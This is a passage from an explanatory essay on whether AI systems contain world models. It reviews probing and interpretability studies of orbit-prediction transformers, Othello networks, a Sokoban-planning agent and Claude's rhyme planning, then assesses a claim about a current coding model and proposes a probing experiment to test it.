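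The follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tests what a network reuses when it learns something new. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the forces right. Instead, the forces it produced fitted a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

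The network may still have a model of the orbits. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, without a law of force, and a network that does the same has a model of how positions change. In Richens and colleagues' sense, a world model consists of accurate predictions of the next state. The network lacks the compact law that would apply to other problems, which is usually what people hope for when they say that a system understands physics.

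The same paper revisits Othello. When networks trained on the game had to learn new tasks from a few examples, they tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike, even if the discs were in different places. This is compatible with the intervention results, which showed only that a network used the board to predict legal moves. A network can do that and still rely on the legal moves when it learns another task.

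### Plans inside agents

Unlike these networks, the Sokoban agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and studying it has produced the most complete evidence so far. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes to read, for each square of the warehouse, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both concern the future, so reading them accurately means reading a plan. The probes did better than similar ones given only the visible board.

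The agent's network performs several rounds of computation before each move, and the probes showed planned routes growing over these rounds and changing when they ran into problems. Giving the agent extra time before its first move improved both the plans and its results. The researchers could also make the agent take a longer route than it would otherwise have chosen by adding the directions found by the probes to the network's activity, so the agent acts on the plans.

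*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained part of the mechanism in a network of the same kind. Parts of the network's memory hold the future moves for each square. The connections between them encode how each action changes a position, which the paper describes as part of a learned transition model. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandons those that hit an obstacle.

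This is an internal representation of dynamics that the agent uses for planning, though its designers built in neither a model nor a planner. No theorem predicted it, because the agent fails the conditions of every theorem that has a similar conclusion. The network's structure did suit the job, since its grid of memory cells matched the grid of squares and it ran several rounds of computation per move.

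For language models, the evidence is more fragmentary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, Claude had already activated the word "rabbit" as a candidate for the end of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the second line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", Claude wrote a line that led up to "green". Claude was planning its own text, though, which doesn't require a model of anything outside that text. The researchers also said their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

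Language models probably learn some dynamics implicitly from their training text. Zhu points out that this text is full of actions and consequences, so predicting the next word sometimes amounts to predicting what an action will do. For example, a model trained on thousands of bug reports has often had to predict what happens after someone deletes a file. The resulting knowledge may still be incoherent, like the taxi networks' map.

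### Judging a claim about a current model

Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index in late 2026. Someone might argue that because it writes working software, it must contain a model of the programs it works on and must use that model to plan its changes.

The premise is true of many tasks but has limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 is therefore a very capable system with known failures, and the optimality theorems don't cover systems of that kind.

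Theorem supports the claim that a bug-fixing model's output must carry information about the program. Suppose a program has one of 16 equally likely bugs, and each needs a different fix. A policy with no information about the bug can succeed at most one time in 16, and a system that always succeeds needs 4 bits about which bug is present. This result is not very interesting, because the model can get those bits by reading the error message. The repaired theorem doesn't establish that the model stores a posterior, since it can reread the code. The extraction theorems don't establish that the environment's dynamics can be recovered from the model, since nobody has shown that it meets a regret bound on the goals they require.

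Experiments show that transformers can learn to represent and use a hidden state that nobody described to them. At least one language model plans some of its words ahead, and a recurrent network trained only by trial and error learned to plan with part of a transition model. Together these results make it quite likely that Fable 5.2 represents something about the programs it edits, such as the value of a variable at a given line, and that this affects what it writes. However, the results come from other networks, most of which were far smaller.

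There is no support for saying that capable AI systems "must" contain a world model, or that the model is a single coherent one that would still work after a detour. Extending the claim to the people who will use the software, or to the system's own training, would require entirely new support.

A researcher with access to the model's internal activity could test a narrower version of the claim. They could give the model a short program and train a linear probe to read the value of a variable halfway through. They would also run the same probe on an untrained copy and check that the value can't be copied from the text. Next, they could change the represented value and see whether the predicted output changes to match, while predictions that don't depend on the variable stay the same. Finally, they could alter a function in the middle of a task, as a roadblock alters a taxi ride, and see whether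 the model's later edits account for the change. If the model passed, it would be reasonable to say that it tracks that variable and uses it. Until then, it is fair to conclude that Fable 5.2 probably represents parts of the programs it works on, but not that it must contain a world model because it performs so well.
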